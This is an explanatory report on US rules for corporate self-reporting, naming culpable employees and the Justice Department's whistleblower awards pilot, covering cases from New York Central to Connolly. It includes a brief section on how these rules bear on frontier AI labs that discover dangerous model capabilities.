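# Naming Culpable Employees, Paying Whistleblowers and Corporate Self-Reporting: The US Rules and Their Effect on AI Labs

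## What choices does a company face when it suspects a crime by its own staff?

Corporate self-reporting is a company's disclosure to the authorities of crimes that its own staff may have committed. The US Department of Justice encourages self-reporting by promising milder treatment to companies that come forward than to those it has to catch. Since a 2015 memo by Sally Yates, then the deputy attorney general, a company that wants credit for cooperating has had to identify the people responsible. In August 2024 the department's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot programme that pays individuals for information about corporate crime. On 10 March 2026 the department issued a single leniency policy, the Corporate Enforcement Policy, for all criminal cases against companies except antitrust cases.

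These rules developed in response to bribery and fraud. They raise a newer question at companies that build the most capable AI systems, where an employee may discover that a product is dangerous before anyone has broken a law.

### How an employee's crime becomes the company's

English common law once held that a corporation could not commit a crime, although its members could. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that position for federal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a freight rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers privately agreed to refund five cents of that to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping his sugar by water. The shippers paid the full rate and then claimed the refund. A federal statute, the Elkins Act, made such rebates a crime and treated an agent's act as the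 railroad's own. A jury convicted the assistant traffic manager, who was fined $6,000, and the company, which was fined $108,000.

The railroad's lawyers objected that no director or shareholder had authorised the rebates, so a fine would take money from innocent shareholders. The justices replied that a company can act only through its agents, and that the laws against rebates had proved unenforceable when only individuals faced punishment. Civil courts already made employers pay for harm their employees did in the course of their work, and the justices went "only a step farther" by extending that rule to criminal law.

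Under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company is liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of his or her duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. Federal prosecutors today take their version of the rule from the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the department's manual. In a 1985 appeal, Automated Medical Laboratories argued that the guilty employee of its subsidiary had served only his own ambition. The court upheld the company's conviction because his promotion depended on the company doing well and staying out of trouble with the Food and Drug Administration. A company can be liable even if it made no money from the crime. It can also be liable for acts that its staff committed against express instructions, as the same court held in 1983.

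The legal test is therefore easy to meet, and any large employer might meet it at some point. Whether the company is then charged depends mostly on the prosecutors' discretion. The Justice Department gives them eleven factors to weigh, including the seriousness of the offence, how far up the hierarchy it reached, the company's record, the quality of its compliance programme (its internal system for preventing and detecting offences), and whether it reported itself and cooperated. The department also advises them that charges may be inappropriate where a single rogue employee offended at a company with a robust programme. The people who commit the crimes ordinarily face prosecution as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*.

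### What prosecutors can do with the company

The mildest outcome is a declination, a decision not to charge, though the company may still have to compensate victims or give up what it gained. The harshest is a conviction, by a jury or through a guilty plea. A company that pleads guilty admits the crime in court, generally the most serious one that prosecutors can readily prove, and may not claim innocence afterwards. A convicted company faces fines and restitution, and often probation with a duty to reform.

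Settlements lie between the two. Under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors file no charge as long as the company keeps to agreed terms. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they file the charge but suspend it. Both have similar terms, such as a fine, reforms, a promise to commit no further crimes and sometimes an outside monitor. If the company complies, the case usually ends after two or three years. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, presents these privately negotiated deals as a way of keeping corporations out of the criminal justice system. The department argues that a conviction can seriously harm employees, pensioners and investors who had no part in the offence, for instance by shutting the company out of government contracts, while an agreement leaves prosecutors free to act if the company breaks it.

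The department wants an agreed statement of facts in every plea, DPA and NPA, and it publishes the agreement unless circumstances are unusual, so a company that settles usually cannot keep the matter secret. Except in antitrust cases and "extraordinary circumstances", a settlement with the company does not protect any individual from prosecution.

### From the first report to the board's decision

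A company's lawyers may learn of a suspected crime through a hotline, a worried manager or an audit. An audit raised the suspicion at the drug maker Upjohn, and the matter led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which still shapes how companies investigate themselves.

In January 1976 outside accountants found that one of Upjohn's foreign subsidiaries had paid foreign officials to win government business. They told the general counsel, Gerard Thomas, who consulted outside lawyers and the chairman, and the company decided to investigate. It sent all its foreign general and area managers a letter signed by the chairman, with a questionnaire about such payments and an instruction to treat the matter as highly confidential. The managers sent their answers directly to Thomas. He and the outside lawyers then interviewed them and about 33 other officers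 and employees. On 26 March Upjohn voluntarily reported certain questionable payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and sent a copy of the report to the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

The IRS immediately opened an investigation. It had the names of everyone the lawyers had interviewed, but it also wanted the questionnaires and interview notes. Upjohn refused, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client from compulsory disclosure. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected this limit because junior and middle-ranking staff can also get a company into legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need. It also gave strong protection to the lawyers' own notes. But the privilege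 doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the government could still ask the same employees what they had done. The IRS had already interviewed about 25 of them.

The decision left open whether the privilege belongs to the company or to the employee being interviewed. If employees could claim it too, they could stop the company from giving their statements to prosecutors. Company lawyers therefore begin interviews with an *Upjohn* warning, sometimes called a "corporate Miranda" warning after the caution that police give to suspects. An American Bar Association task force drafted a model text, which appears in *Upjohn Warnings* (2009). In it, the lawyer tells the employee that she represents the company, not the employee. She explains that the conversation is privileged, but that the privilege belongs solely to the company, which may waive it and disclose the conversation to the government without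 telling the employee. She also tells the employee to keep the conversation confidential from everyone except his own lawyer.

The interview puts the employee in an uncomfortable position. If he asks whether he needs a lawyer, the company's lawyer can tell him only that he has the right to one. If he refuses to talk, most companies' policies allow them to discipline or dismiss him. If he lies, the government may treat the lie as an offence. Keeping the interview privileged does little to protect him. Prosecutors may not ask a company to waive its privilege, but they can ask for the facts that came out of its interviews, and a company that wants credit for cooperation has to supply them.

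The ABA task force noted that the duty of silence covers an interview's questions and answers, so an employee may still report the underlying wrongdoing to law enforcement, although trade secrets complicate the matter. The contractor KBR went further, warning interviewees that they could lose their jobs if they discussed even the subject matter of an interview with outsiders without first clearing it with its lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Keep This Between Us—and the Government* recounts that the SEC feared such a warning would stifle whistleblowing, and that in 2015 KBR agreed to pay $130,000 and change its practice, without admitting wrongdoing.

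Once the lawyers have an idea of what happened, the board must decide whether to tell prosecutors, which it is generally not required to do. Podgor, a law professor at Stetson University, and a co-author observe in the *Boston College Law Review* that an internal investigation lets a company look into an allegation quietly. The directors may then dismiss the offenders, repair the damage and say nothing. The Department of Justice accepts that it cannot compel a company to volunteer what it has learned, although it can subpoena records and witnesses. It also accepts that refusing to cooperate is not in itself evidence of guilt.

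A company may prefer to stay silent because the offence may never come out, whereas a report makes an investigation close to certain, as Upjohn found. A report also doesn't guarantee leniency, since prosecutors may charge even the most cooperative company if they think the interests of justice require it. The argument for reporting early is that, under the department's principles, a disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company makes it promptly, had no existing legal duty to make it, and acts before an investigation or exposure by someone else is imminent. Each week of internal inquiry puts that status at risk, so the department encourages companies to come forward before they know all the facts.

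The 2026 policy gives the board a clearer idea of what the company would gain by self-reporting. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, it is the first department-wide framework to tie self-reporting, cooperation and repair to prescribed outcomes, from declinations down to non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) and reduced penalties. A company that reports only to a civil regulator, and not to the Justice Department, will usually get no benefit under the policy, as Governance Intelligence's *DOJ unveils nationwide policy to boost corporate self-reporting* (2026) explains. Upjohn, which went to the SEC and the IRS, would probably not qualify today. According to the same article, timing is the hard part for general counsel, who must learn enough to justify a disclosure and still make it early enough to count.

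### Who might speak first

Someone else may also report the offence to prosecutors before the directors decide whether to do so. At least three parties could make such a report, and their interests differ.

The company's leaders want a declination or, failing that, a cheap settlement. They are the best equipped of the three because they have lawyers, documents and the power to question staff. But part of what they can offer prosecutors is evidence against their own colleagues, perhaps including people present when the board votes.

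An innocent employee, such as an accountant who notices strange invoices, will usually want the conduct to stop and to keep her job and reputation. Since 2024 she may also hope for a whistleblower award. If she reports internally, the company decides whether to tell the government, and its lawyers, who do not represent her, will write the account of who knew what. If she goes to the government herself, the company loses that choice and she risks retaliation.

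The culpable employee knows the most and has the most to lose. The 2026 policy applies only to companies, according to A&O Shearman's law firm note *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* (2026), so his employer's declination does not protect him. It may harm him, because the company has to name him to get it. He can keep quiet and hope to escape prosecution, or he can hire a lawyer, approach prosecutors himself and offer testimony in exchange for lighter treatment. His confession would be unusually damaging to the company, because *respondeat superior* attributes his acts and intent to it.

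### Where AI labs come in

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, and often while training it, a lab runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone do serious harm. The testers pick a threat, such as an attack on a computer network or the making of a biological weapon, and break it into tasks that they can score. They give the model tools and repeated attempts, often using a version without the usual safety refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They then compare the results with the performance of human experts or with a danger threshold that the lab set beforehand. At that stage the model may exist only on the lab's own servers. Outside testers see it if the lab lets them in, usually late and for a short time, and the public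 sees it after release. The lab's own researchers are therefore nearly always the first to learn of a danger. Like Upjohn's accountants, they know something that outsiders do not, but a dangerous model is not in itself evidence that anybody committed a crime.

Boards have less and less time to decide what to do about ordinary corporate crime. The Justice Department's 2026 policy also changed the rules on whistleblowers, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) warns clients that the new timing rules make fast investigations and early decisions more important. The incentives are difficult in combination because the department rewards a company for reporting a crime, requires it to name the people responsible for the full reward, and offers money to colleagues who played no meaningful part in the crime if they report it first.

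## Must a company name the people responsible to earn leniency?

A company that wants credit for cooperating with the Justice Department must identify everyone involved in the offence, whatever their rank. The department adopted this rule in September 2015, narrowed it in 2018 and restored it in 2021, and it still applies in 2026. A company may refuse to name anyone, but it then gets no credit for any other help it gives.

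### The Yates memo

In the years after the 2008 financial crisis, the Justice Department collected record fines from large companies but punished few of their executives. On 9 September 2015, Sally Yates sent federal prosecutors a memo that the Stanford University library's catalogue describes as a tacit acknowledgement of criticism on this point.

Yates (2015) wrote in *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing* that it is hard to prosecute individuals for corporate misconduct. Many people share in a large company's decisions, so prosecutors struggle to prove that any one of them had the knowledge and criminal intent that a conviction requires. Senior executives are especially hard to convict because they often work at a distance from the conduct. Investigators also have to reconstruct events from documents that can number in the millions.

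Her answer was to make the companies do more of this work. Under the memo's first step, a company gets no credit for cooperating unless it identifies "all individuals involved in or responsible for the misconduct at issue", whatever their position or seniority, and gives prosecutors all the facts about what they did. It can't pick which facts to disclose or avoid the duty by choosing not to look for them. Naming people only makes the company eligible for credit. Prosecutors then decide how much to give using older criteria, such as the speed and thoroughness of its internal investigation.

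The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when they fine a convicted company, already treated the ability to identify the culprits as a "prime test" of whether the company had disclosed what it knew. Yates applied a similar test earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and on what terms. She also extended it to civil cases, including suits under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

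The other five steps were instructions to the department's own lawyers:

- They were to investigate individuals from the beginning of a case. Yates expected this to persuade lower-ranking employees to give evidence against people above them.
- Criminal and civil lawyers were to keep each other informed, so that conduct too hard to prove in a criminal trial might still lead to a lawsuit.
- The rule that a settlement with the company does not shield individuals was to cover civil claims as well as criminal charges.
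- Prosecutors needed a clear plan for the individual cases before they settled with the company, because the legal time limit for bringing charges might otherwise expire. If they decided to charge nobody, they had to record their reasons and get a superior's approval.
- Civil lawyers were to consider suing culpable people even if those people could not pay a large judgment, since Yates thought that such suits would deter others in the long run.

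Yates told prosecutors to compare a company's account with their own findings and check that the company had not played down anybody's role. If a company settled before the inquiry into individuals had finished, the agreement had to require it to keep supplying information and state the penalty for failing to do so.

### The change of 2018

Prosecutors did not always apply the rule. Rosenstein, who then held Yates's old post, told a conference on foreign bribery law in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Delivers Remarks* (2018) that the department had found cases where strict enforcement would have blocked settlements and wasted resources. He admitted that he had at first thought the rule a great idea, but he had come to see it as unworkable in some large cases. If the government alleges that the routine work of many employees over many years was part of an illegal scheme, a company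 cannot practically list everyone who played some part in it. The task is even harder when the company and the government both want to settle but disagree about how far the misconduct went.

From November 2018, a company had to identify only the people who were "substantially involved in or responsible for" the criminal conduct. Rosenstein wanted to know who had authorised the misconduct and what they knew. He did not want companies to prolong investigations just to collect information about minor participants whom prosecutors were unlikely to charge. A company that did not make a good-faith effort to identify the main participants would still get no leniency.

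He loosened the rules further for civil cases, where the government mainly aims to recover money. Its lawyers could now give partial credit for useful help, and they could again consider an individual's ability to pay when deciding whether to sue. But to earn any credit, a company still had to disclose all wrongdoing by senior managers and directors.

Under the 2018 wording, the company made the first judgement about whose part in the misconduct had been substantial, so its lawyers would help decide which of its staff came to the government's attention.

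### Monaco's two memos

Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general under President Biden, ended this discretion on 28 October 2021. A company again had to provide all non-privileged information about all the individuals involved. Monaco argued that the 2018 distinction was confusing in practice and gave companies too much say over whom they disclosed. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Announces Major Policy Changes* also describes the changes she announced that day on companies' past misconduct and outside monitors. A company would again have to report a clerk who processed a false invoice without asking questions, and prosecutors would decide whether her role mattered.

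Eleven months later, *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (Monaco, 2022) addressed the timing of these disclosures. A company could comply with the 2021 rule and still hand over its evidence so late that the time limit for charges had passed or the supporting evidence had disappeared. To receive full credit, a company now had to produce the facts about individuals early enough to give prosecutors a real opportunity to charge them. It was to prioritize the evidence most useful for judging individual guilt, such as a suspect's messages from the period of the offence. Prosecutors had to assess the company's promptness in every settlement and reduce or remove its credit for undue or intentional delay.

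Yates had asked for a plan for the individual cases before the company settled. Monaco also told prosecutors to "strive to complete" the investigations of individuals, and to seek any warranted charges, before the corporate settlement or at the same time. A prosecutor who wanted to settle with the company first had to write a memo covering everyone who might be culpable, the remaining work and a plan for finishing it in time. A senior official had to approve both the memo and the settlement. The word "strive" leaves room for exceptions, but the department has since added this approval procedure to its manual for prosecutors.

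The 2022 memo also addressed a complaint the railroad's lawyers had made in 1909, that a corporate fine takes money from innocent shareholders. Monaco wanted companies to recover some of the cost from the people responsible through clawbacks, terms that let an employer take back money it has already paid an employee. Companies could also hold part of an executive's pay in escrow until it was clear there had been no misconduct. When judging a compliance programme, prosecutors were to check whether the company had tried to use such terms after discovering a crime. They were also to consider whether its pay or severance agreements contained non-disclosure or non-disparagement clauses that kept criminal conduct from becoming public.

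### What survives in the current policy

The rule remained in place after the change of administration in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, as revised on 12 May 2025, makes full cooperation one of the conditions for a declination. To cooperate fully, a company must disclose all relevant non-privileged facts about everyone involved in or responsible for the misconduct, "regardless of their position, status, or seniority". This includes customers, competitors and agents as well as its own staff.

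The March 2026 policy largely carried over the 2025 text and replaced the separate policies of the Justice Department's divisions and local U.S. Attorneys' offices, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026). *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, compares the two versions and lists no change that removes the duty to name individuals. Two of the changes may affect how prosecutors reward companies for naming individuals. Prosecutors must now consider a company's size, sophistication and finances when they assess its cooperation, which could help a small firm that cannot afford an exhaustive search. They must also explain in the settlement why the company received the credit it did.

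The Justice Department lists "holding culpable individuals accountable" among the aims of its 2026 policy, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026). The policy protects only the company, so a decision not to prosecute it (a declination) can be based on evidence that sends a former sales director to prison.

A company that misses out on a declination, for example by reporting too late, must still identify the individuals responsible if it wants a smaller fine. The Department of Justice's general principles for prosecuting companies make this a condition of any cooperation credit.

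### What the company has to hand over

Full disclosure requires much more than a list of names. The company must give prosecutors the facts its internal investigation has found, attribute them to specific sources instead of supplying a general narrative, and provide updates as the investigation proceeds. It must preserve and produce documents, including those held abroad, and say where it found them and who wrote them. It must tell prosecutors about evidence it knows others hold. It must also make employees with relevant information available for interview, and former employees where possible, subject to their constitutional right to remain silent.

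To meet the separate remediation requirement, the company must also appropriately discipline employees who took part in the crime, those who failed in their oversight and those who supervised the area where it occurred. An employee may therefore be dismissed, lose past pay and be prosecuted, partly on evidence that his employer collected.

Privilege covers the lawyers' interviews but, as *Upjohn* established, not the underlying facts, so the company has to separate the two. Suppose an accounts clerk tells the company's lawyer that a regional director ordered her to record a bribe as a consulting fee. The lawyer writes a memo of the interview and adds an opinion on whether the clerk is truthful. The company may withhold the memo, and prosecutors may not request it if it is privileged. But to earn credit, the company must tell them that the director gave the order, unless it has already provided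 the identical information in another form. It also has to attribute facts to their sources, so prosecutors may well learn that the clerk is the witness.

Companies and employees sometimes sign joint defence agreements, under which their lawyers share information in confidence. Prosecutors may not penalise a company for signing one or ask it not to. But an agreement may bar the company from passing on facts that it needs to disclose for credit, so the department suggests drafting these agreements flexibly enough to avoid this.

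A company that makes a good-faith effort but cannot identify everyone responsible may still earn credit, for example if an employee refuses to talk or foreign law forbids transferring a document. The company must explain the obstacle.

The department also argues that facts about individuals can help the company. Under *respondeat superior*, a company would be liable if any one of several executives approved a crime, so prosecutors may not need to know which one did. If the time limit for charges is about to expire, they may charge the company without finding out, even though knowing might have justified a milder outcome.

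If a company is not seeking leniency, the authorities have to compel it to provide names, as Alabama tried to do with a subpoena for the names of OpenAI staff.

### How far prosecutors may push

The Constitution limits what the government may do to a suspect, but it generally does not stop a private employer from dismissing someone for refusing to answer questions. Because prosecutors can influence employers, courts have had to decide when an employer's pressure on its staff counts as government action.

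*United States v. Stein* arose from an investigation of the accounting firm KPMG for selling unlawful tax shelters. Under a 2003 Justice Department memo, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company could count its payment of culpable employees' legal fees against it. KPMG had usually paid its people's legal costs without limit. During the investigation, it capped the payments at $400,000 a person, made them conditional on cooperation with the government and stopped them for anyone who was charged. The firm obtained a deferred prosecution agreement in 2005, and prosecutors charged a group of its former partners and employees.

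Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled in 2006 that the prosecutors had violated the defendants' rights, and in 2007 he dismissed the charges against thirteen of them. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal in August 2008. It held that the government was responsible for KPMG's change of policy, because KPMG had acted under the government's overwhelming influence, and that the government had deprived the defendants of their right to counsel.

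The Department of Justice issued new principles on the day of the appeal ruling. Its manual now forbids prosecutors to consider whether a company is paying its employees' lawyers, or to ask it to stop. Prosecutors may still ask who is paying whom, for instance to check for a conflict of interest, and may treat the payments as obstruction of justice if the company makes them conditional on employees telling a story it knows to be false. A company may still cut off the fees for its own reasons, as far as its contracts and state law allow.

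In *United States v. Connolly*, prosecutors accused Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, who had worked at Deutsche Bank, of helping to manipulate Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The bank's outside lawyers, from Paul, Weiss, had interviewed Black several times while reporting regularly to the authorities, and he risked his job if he refused. The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), a case about police officers, that prosecutors may not use statements that the government obtains by threatening a person with dismissal. In May 2019 Judge Colleen McMahon found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation to the bank and its lawyers, and had therefore compelled Black's statements itself.

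Black gained little from this finding, because McMahon also concluded that the prosecutors had not used his statements against him. An appeals court overturned both men's convictions in January 2022 because the government had failed to prove that the bank's rate submissions were false. The court did not decide whether the interviews were unconstitutional.

In its manual, the department now promises not to direct a company's internal investigation. Prosecutors may ask the company to postpone a step, such as interviewing a particular witness, but only for a limited time and a defined purpose. Paul, Weiss notes that the 2026 policy narrowed this power slightly. A request must now serve a "specific" investigative purpose, where the 2025 text required a "legitimate" one, and companies may take legally required steps if they notify the department first.

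Both cases depended on unusually close government involvement. In *Gilman v. Marsh & McLennan* (2016), the same appeals court sided with an insurance broker that, while under investigation, had dismissed two executives who refused to be interviewed by its lawyers. The court reasoned that a company has good reasons of its own to question staff it suspects of a crime. An employee whose company is merely hoping for leniency will therefore find it hard to rely on *Connolly*.

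### Did more individuals face charges after 2015?

The published figures give no clear sign that they did. Rosenstein reported in November 2018 that over the previous year the department had announced charges against more than 30 individuals under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials. It had also announced 19 convictions and reached eight corporate settlements. But he gave no comparable numbers for the years before the Yates memo, and the individuals did not necessarily work for the eight companies that settled.

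He also said that white-collar prosecutions of all kinds had risen from 2017 to 2018, to more than 6,500 defendants. But the 2015 rule was already in force in 2017, and the total includes many frauds that have nothing to do with large companies. Over a longer period the trend was downward. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains the government's case records, counted more than 10,000 white-collar prosecutions in the 2011 fiscal year and projected about half as many for 2020. Its categories may differ from the department's, but a fall that large is hard to reconcile with a broad increase in prosecutions of individuals.

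The memo was meant to change how often prosecutors who settle with a company also charge the people who committed its crime, but neither series measures this. For the years before the memo, the law professor Brandon Garrett found that prosecutors had charged individuals in about a third of the cases from 2001 to 2014 in which a company received a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. Most of those charged were not top executives. A comparable count for the years since 2015 would be much better evidence of the memo's effect than the department's annual totals, but Rosenstein's speech did not include one.

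Critics object that the naming rule produces scapegoats, because a company can name junior staff while its executives escape punishment. The company hires the lawyers who investigate, and the written evidence points first to the people who sent the emails and booked the payments. An executive who set an impossible sales target may have left no evidence of criminal intent. Yates herself acknowledged that such executives were hard to convict.

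The department replies that its rules expressly target senior people. The company must name those involved regardless of seniority, and prosecutors must check that its account does not minimise anyone's role. Under the manual, prosecutors should pursue provable charges, particularly against high-level officers, even if the company offers to plead guilty, and a company should not escape liability "merely by offering up its directors, officers, employees, or agents". Junior employees who face charges can bargain by testifying against their superiors. When Monaco announced the 2021 changes, she urged prosecutors to be bold in bringing cases against executives and accepted that they would lose some.

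These safeguards work only if prosecutors have the time and evidence to test what a company tells them, and the company has mixed incentives to tell them everything. If it conceals an executive's part in a crime and prosecutors find out, it forfeits all credit. But disclosing the executive's part can also hurt the company, because prosecutors treat management's involvement as a sign that wrongdoing was pervasive, and a company can lose its declination if wrongdoing was pervasive. A company whose chief executive approved bribes therefore has more to lose from full disclosure than one whose salesman acted alone in paying them.

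## How do the Justice Department's whistleblower awards work?

If a company hides an executive's part in a crime, or never reports the crime, prosecutors need an insider who is willing to talk. Under the Criminal Division's Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program (the awards pilot), a person whose information leads the government to seize more than $1 million may receive a share of the money. The pilot opened on 1 August 2024 and runs for three years, after which the department will decide whether to extend it.

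The Department of Justice, rather than Congress, created the pilot. Its guidance (Department of Justice, 2024) relies on an older law that lets the attorney general pay for information leading to a forfeiture, the seizure of money or property tied to a crime. Awards therefore come only from forfeited assets, and a whistleblower whose tip sends an executive to prison but produces no forfeiture receives nothing. The law permits payment but does not require it, so nobody has a right to an award.

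### Which crimes the pilot covers

Other federal agencies already paid for tips about some corporate crimes. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Monaco cited in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks on New Corporate Whistleblower Awards*, set up award programmes at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator. Each agency pays only for tips about matters within its own jurisdiction. The False Claims Act also lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep part of what the suit recovers (known as *qui tam*). Monaco wanted the pilot to cover crimes that these schemes missed.

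The pilot began with four subject areas: crimes involving financial institutions, bribery of foreign officials, bribery of American officials, and health care fraud not covered by the False Claims Act, mostly against private insurers, patients and investors. Argentieri, who then led the Criminal Division, illustrated the gaps in existing award programs with recent cases in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks on New*. Bribery cases against international commodity traders had produced six corporate settlements or pleas, 20 convictions of individuals and more than $1.7 billion in penalties. None of the companies had issued securities in the United States, so their employees could not have claimed SEC awards. She also cited the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which had failed to register with American financial regulators.

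In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who led the division under the new administration, added four more areas. As National Law Review's *DOJ Adds Procurement Fraud, Tariff, Sanctions, and Immigration Violations* reports, these were:

- procurement fraud and fraud on federal programmes;
- trade, tariff and customs fraud;
- violations of federal immigration law;
- sanctions violations, material support for terrorists, and offences that help drug cartels and other international criminal organisations.

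The update was meant to match the administration's enforcement priorities, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. It did not change the rules on eligibility or the size of awards, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* (2025). The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page still listed all eight areas in October 2026. None of them covers a dangerous product as such, which matters for AI labs.

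A person cannot claim from the pilot if another federal programme would have rewarded her for reporting the same scheme. An employee who reports an accounting fraud at a listed company only to the Criminal Division may therefore get nothing, because the pilot excludes her and she gave the SEC no tip to reward. The department advises anyone in doubt to report to both. The areas added to the pilot in 2025 include procurement fraud, but the exclusion would seem to rule out anyone who could bring a *qui tam* suit over it.

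### What the whistleblower has to bring

The information must be original, meaning it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. An accountant who notices payments to a shell company has independent knowledge of them. An outsider's analysis can also count as original if she compares public customs filings and finds a pattern of false declarations that nobody had noticed.

The information must also be new to the department or add materially to what it already knows. A bookkeeper who explains payments the agents had not understood could still qualify, even if the department opened its investigation before the tip arrived.

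The report must be voluntary, so the whistleblower normally has to come forward before investigators ask her about the matter. The guidance is inconsistent about whether a report can qualify once an investigation has begun. Its definition of a voluntary report requires that there be no government investigation, but another provision allows awards to people who contribute significantly to one already under way. The department decides every claim, so it would have to resolve the conflict.

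A whistleblower submits a form under penalty of perjury and must tell prosecutors everything she knows, including her own part in the misconduct. She must then help with the investigation, which can mean testifying at trial or working under the supervision of federal agents. She can remain anonymous at first if a lawyer files for her, but the department must verify her identity before it pays. It promises not to publish information that would identify her, but it may have to reveal her identity to a defendant in a court case.

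Some information does not qualify for an award, however useful. A whistleblower generally cannot use what she learned in a conversation covered by attorney-client privilege, so an employee who hears of a bribe only from the company's lawyers can't get an award for reporting it. Allegations taken entirely from news reports or court hearings don't qualify either, unless she was their source. Information she obtained by breaking criminal law is also excluded, and prosecutors may charge her for how she got it.

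### Which insiders cannot claim

The people best placed to find corporate crime face the tightest limits on awards. An officer, director or partner cannot qualify for an award with allegations that someone else brought to them, or with facts they learned through the company's system for handling complaints. Compliance and internal audit staff cannot use what they learned in their jobs, and neither can outside firms that a company hires to investigate. The same is true of public accountants who discover a client's violation during a legally required audit, so Upjohn's accountants would probably not have qualified.

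The likely reason is that companies rely on these people to make internal reporting work. If a compliance officer could earn millions by taking an employee's complaint to prosecutors, employees would have less reason to trust her with it and she would have less reason to fix the problem.

Any of these insiders may still claim an award if they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent a crime likely to harm national security, cause violence, or cause imminent physical or financial harm to others. They may also claim if they reasonably believe that the company will obstruct an investigation. Officers, directors, and compliance and audit staff also become eligible 120 days after raising the matter with their supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. This 120-day rule does not apply to outside investigators and accountants. Ordinary employees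 who report internally must go to the department within 120 days if they want the date of their internal report to count for an award.

An executive who witnessed the crime himself can avoid these exclusions, but the department may still reduce or refuse his award if he managed the people involved, ignored warning signs or helped create a culture that neglected compliance.

Anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime is ineligible. This covers people who directed, planned or initiated it and people who knowingly profited from it. The department may make an exception for someone whose role was so small that they were plainly among the least culpable, a standard it borrows from the federal Sentencing Guidelines. For example, if an accounts clerk recorded a bribe as a consulting fee on a regional director's orders, the director could not claim an award. The clerk might be able to claim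 one if she did little else and received only her ordinary pay, but a special bonus for her part in the scheme would count as profiting from it.

Some other people are ineligible regardless of what they know, including elected or appointed foreign officials and employees of the department or of law enforcement agencies. Close relatives and housemates of the department's staff are also ineligible. Companies can't claim awards either, so a business that reports a competitor's bribery won't receive one.

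### How much an award can be

The department may pay up to 30% of the first $100 million in net proceeds, and up to 5% of the next $400 million. It pays nothing on amounts above $500 million. If *F* is the net forfeiture in millions of dollars, and more than 1, the highest possible award is:

0.30 × min(*F*, 100) + 0.05 × max(0, min(*F*, 500) − 100)

A net forfeiture of $300 million therefore yields at most $40 million, with up to $30 million from the first $100 million and up to $10 million from the remaining $200 million. The maximum award is $50 million, which requires a net forfeiture of at least $500 million. Whistleblowers who contribute to the same case share a single maximum.

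These are upper limits. The department presumes it will pay the full 30% only on the first $10 million, or $3 million, and only if it decides that an award is appropriate and finds no reason to reduce it. Above $10 million, it may pay any percentage up to the limit. It may pay more to someone who gave especially useful help, reported internally first or suffered unusual hardship. It may pay less to someone who delayed without good reason or interfered with the company's own inquiry.

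The net forfeiture is what remains after the department deducts the costs of the forfeiture and certain costs of the investigation. The department must then fully compensate individual victims who qualify before it pays the whistleblower, although it can pay the whistleblower before compensating companies or government agencies. If patients and private investors lost $290 million in a fraud that produced a $300 million net forfeiture, repaying them would leave only $10 million for an award, although the formula allows $40 million. A whistleblower in a bribery case with the same forfeiture could receive much more, because the case may have no individual victims with a claim. When the department checks whether a case has passed the $1 million threshold, it excludes forfeitures that result from the whistleblower's own meaningful participation in the crime.

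### Whether the pilot has paid anyone

When a case ends in a qualifying forfeiture, the department publishes it online, and the whistleblower has 90 days to file a claim form. Officials then decide whether to pay and how much. The whistleblower cannot appeal the decision or ask a court to review it. The department can change the pilot's rules, but it promises to judge each tip by the rules in force when the tip arrived, even if the pilot has since ended.

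The pilot had probably paid nobody by early October 2026, more than two years after it began. The department's programme page, updated on 6 October, listed no awards and described the claim forms as "available soon", so whistleblowers had no ordinary way to claim. The page doesn't rule out a payment by some other route. The department must notify Congress of any award above $500,000, but it doesn't have to publish the notice.

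Some delay was inevitable because investigators have to build a case, prosecutors have to win or settle it, and the forfeiture has to become final. But the department could have issued the forms before any case ended. A potential whistleblower in 2026 had a detailed formula but no known example of the department applying it.

### How the SEC's terms differ

The Department of Justice modelled its whistleblower pilot on the award programmes of the SEC, the CFTC and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, according to the department's *Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024) fact sheet. The SEC's programme is the best known. It has paid more than $2.2 billion since it began in 2011, according to Mondaq's *Whistleblowers Welcomed*.

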